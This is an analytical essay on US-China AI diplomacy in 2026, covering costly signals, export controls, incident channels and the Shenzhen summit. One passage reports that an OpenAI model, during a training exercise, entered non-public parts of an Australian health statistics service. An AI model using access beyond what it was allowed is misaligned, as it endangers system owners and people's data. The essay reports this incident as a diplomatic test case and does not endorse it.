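Inspection of data centres is a good signal because it would hurt a hostile government much more than an honest one. It would expose a planned surprise bid for dominance, whereas a United States that was only competing would mainly risk its commercial secrets. Written reports are weaker evidence, since officials could leave a secret site out of them. Inspectors could look for missing sites by comparing the number of advanced chips that TSMC delivers with the number in the reported data centres.

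Published criteria for export controls would be the easiest measure to verify. Washington could state which chips it will always allow China to buy, which it will refuse, and what would lead it to relax a rule. A government that wanted to keep widening its lead over China would find fixed limits on its controls inconvenient. But publishing a rule's purpose can also alarm its target if the stated aim is to hold back even companies with no military work, as it was with the November 2026 chip rule.

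A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons is worth having for safety, but it is weak evidence that Washington is not seeking dominance. Even an aggressive government does not want a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake, and foreign inspectors could hardly examine the software in a command bunker. A promise not to use AI to attack the other side's nuclear command systems would be more relevant, because a bid for dominance might well depend on such attacks. But Beijing could not verify that promise before a war either.

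Exchanges on testing have the same limitation. Any developer wants to know whether its model will deceive users or escape control, so even a government seeking dominance would gladly compare testing methods. It would be much less willing to let Chinese experts test its most advanced unreleased model. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin on November 24, 2026, that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong.

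A government risks almost nothing by setting up an incident channel, but it would be admitting a weakness if it reported a failure its rival knew nothing about. Repeated honest reports could therefore build trust in a way that the channel's existence does not. The two sides would first have to agree on what to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) mentions a possible test case. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were not open to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. American officials might regard this as a company matter, while Chinese officials might want to know at once that an American model had broken into a government system.

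Changing official language is the easiest of these measures, but Trump could stop promising "dominance" and resume a week later. Dropping a slogan that voters like would still offer some reassurance, because it would lose him a little support. Replacing "super intelligence" with a clearer term would also help with other agreements.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments took up several of these ideas in 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that their delegations discussed guardrails for the most powerful models at the Beijing summit in May and planned a protocol to keep those models from criminals and other non-state groups. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, and thought Beijing wanted to talk because of that lead.

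The next step came in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson as saying that the two sides held their first AI dialogue as part of those negotiations. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

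Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026) reports that on the day of their meeting Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". The two leaders agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ slightly on the name of the technology and the timing of the next exchange. The White House said "by November 2026", and the Chinese government said "in November 2026". As Berkowitz noted, it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

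American and Chinese officials soon described the dialogue's limits differently. Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On September 28 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, but that China was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

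The fullest public account of what Beijing wanted from the November round comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster. In 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss"), it cites people involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations and suggests three topics:

- a shared way of grading AI risks, including what counts as serious loss of control
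- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, with consequences for failing to report
- a place for AI governance in wider exchanges, with more countries taking part

Bessent described the American agenda for the dialogue in New York on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Like the Chinese agenda, Bessent's covered incidents, but he did not mention penalties for failing to report them or a role for other countries.

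On November 16 the Commerce Department issued its rule on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The same day, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether a US agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains would affect the coming summit. China News Service reports that spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" groups in AI, but said of the summit only that the two sides were in contact about it.

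Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the chip rule took effect. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The American account of what they agreed on comes mainly from Bessent's television interview the next day, which Lawder and Chiacu describe. Xiong (2026) gives Xinhua's account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*.

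| Subject | Bessent | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act alone in major military actions. | No military agreement mentioned |
| AI safety | The two countries agreed on human involvement and other safeguards for military use. | Xi called for closer coordination on security risks and for AI always to remain under human control. |
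| Competition | American laboratories must keep their lead, as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. | Not mentioned |
| Chips | The H200 remains the best chip that China can buy, and Washington has curtailed remote access. | Not mentioned |
| Next step | Another meeting in Miami in mid-December | An action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability" |

Bessent said at one point that the military commitment covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that it covered only major operations. Under the narrower version, a drone swarm could choose its own targets in a small engagement. Xinhua did not report the commitment, so it is hard to know which version Xi accepted.

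Trump told the regional summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This position is compatible with a U.S.-China agreement, but it rules out the kind of international inspectorate that verified some nuclear treaties.

The November round of the AI dialogue may not have taken place. On November 17 the two governments still had not announced a date for it, and a week later Abiri described it as yet to come. By December 5 there seems to have been no public report of a meeting or any decisions. Officials may have talked privately, or may have treated the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange.

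### Whether the 2026 steps were costly signals

None of the American steps in 2026 would have seriously hindered a bid for dominance. Washington accepted no limit on training, opened no data centre to inspection and did not promise to stop adding chip controls. Even a government seeking dominance would have had good reason to set up a dialogue and an incident channel, because both reduce the risk that a misunderstanding leads its rival to attack.

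The earlier belief calculation, again with invented numbers, gives a sense of scale. Suppose the United States would have agreed to the dialogue and the channel with a probability of 0.8 if it sought dominance and 0.9 if it were merely competing. The likelihood ratio is 0.89, so a Chinese official who began with a 30% belief in a dominance bid would move to about 28%. If the official then judged the chip rule twice as likely under a dominance bid as under competition, that belief would rise to about 43%. An official who thought ordinary competition explained the rule almost as well might use a ratio of 1.125 and would return to 30%.

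The timing of the rule probably matters less than its content. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua had suggested in August that both sides avoid new restrictions just before a meeting, but Washington issued this one three days beforehand. The Commerce Department said Bessent's own Treasury had helped direct and write the rule, so Chinese officials could not easily blame a rival agency for undermining his diplomacy. They could reasonably conclude that the United States would offer talks on safety without giving up anything in the competition.

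On the other hand, a government trying to lull Beijing would have waited until after the summit to act. By acting first, Washington at least avoided making friendly promises and then surprising Xi with a restriction. But Caixin reported on November 24 that the United States had, not long after the summit, added several Southeast Asian companies to its export blacklist, including one connected to Alibaba.

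The dialogue can still reduce the risk of war even if Beijing and Washington each remain convinced that the other wants to dominate it. In an article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for reporting incidents and a common understanding of how to respond, so either could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Agreement on those points would help prevent such a mistake.

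### Objections to reassurance

One objection is that China may be greedy as well as fearful, and would treat American concessions as weakness. This objection is strong against measures that add to Chinese power, such as selling better chips or accepting a training limit that binds only Americans. It is much weaker against inspections or incident reports, which give Beijing information but little new capability. Washington can also proceed in small steps and stop if China does not reciprocate. Kydd's theory supports modest early concessions because a state can learn from the response before it risks more.

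Verification may also expose secrets. CSET acknowledges tensions between transparency, privacy and security. An inspector who counts chips might learn how a company connects them, and an attacker could use a list of data centres to choose targets. The two governments could start with less sensitive facts, such as a site's total chips and electricity use, and exclude code and model weights. Kyle Chan, now at Brookings, similarly suggests beginning with limited exchanges of technical information. But minimal disclosure will reassure almost nobody, so this approach works only if the two sides later exchange more.

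The third objection is that a later president could cancel everything. Ng reports that in Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Chinese officials can see that this promise covers only the two leaders' time in power. Trump also set a precedent when he revoked Biden's 2023 order, including its reporting requirement for large training runs, on his first day back in office.

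A law or a treaty would last longer than an executive order, although a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Physical measures are also harder to reverse quickly, because a government that had kept its computing power below an agreed level would need time to build more. Even a measure that a president could end overnight, such as inspections, has some value, because expelling the inspectors would warn Beijing. The warning would be useful only if China had time to respond, and a very rapid advance towards superintelligence might not leave enough.

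### What China could do to reassure Washington

American officials face the same problem when they read Chinese promises. A country that is catching up has a particular reason to appear harmless until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Washington will therefore discount Chinese offers to forgo what China cannot yet do. For example, Chinese laboratories are short of advanced chips, so a high limit on training runs might not constrain them for years.

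Opening large data centres to inspection would be more convincing, because China would immediately give up some secrecy. Beijing could begin with a few sites and invite American experts to check that the reported chips were there. It could also explain how it would supervise a project such as Zhipu's "fully self-training" model, and report serious failures at Chinese laboratories before foreigners discovered them.

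China's open models already give Washington some reassurance, since a government planning to gain a secret and decisive lead would not normally let its companies publish their best work. However, the companies have commercial reasons to publish, and Bessent complained that attackers were using Chinese models. Requiring tests for dangerous cyber abilities before release, and sharing the results, would address that complaint but place some burden on Chinese developers.

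Beijing could also confirm in its own words the commitment on military AI that Bessent says Xi accepted, and specify whether it covers all decisions to use force or only major operations. Such a statement would be easy to make, but Chinese leaders would find it harder to deny later, and American officials would at least know what China had promised.
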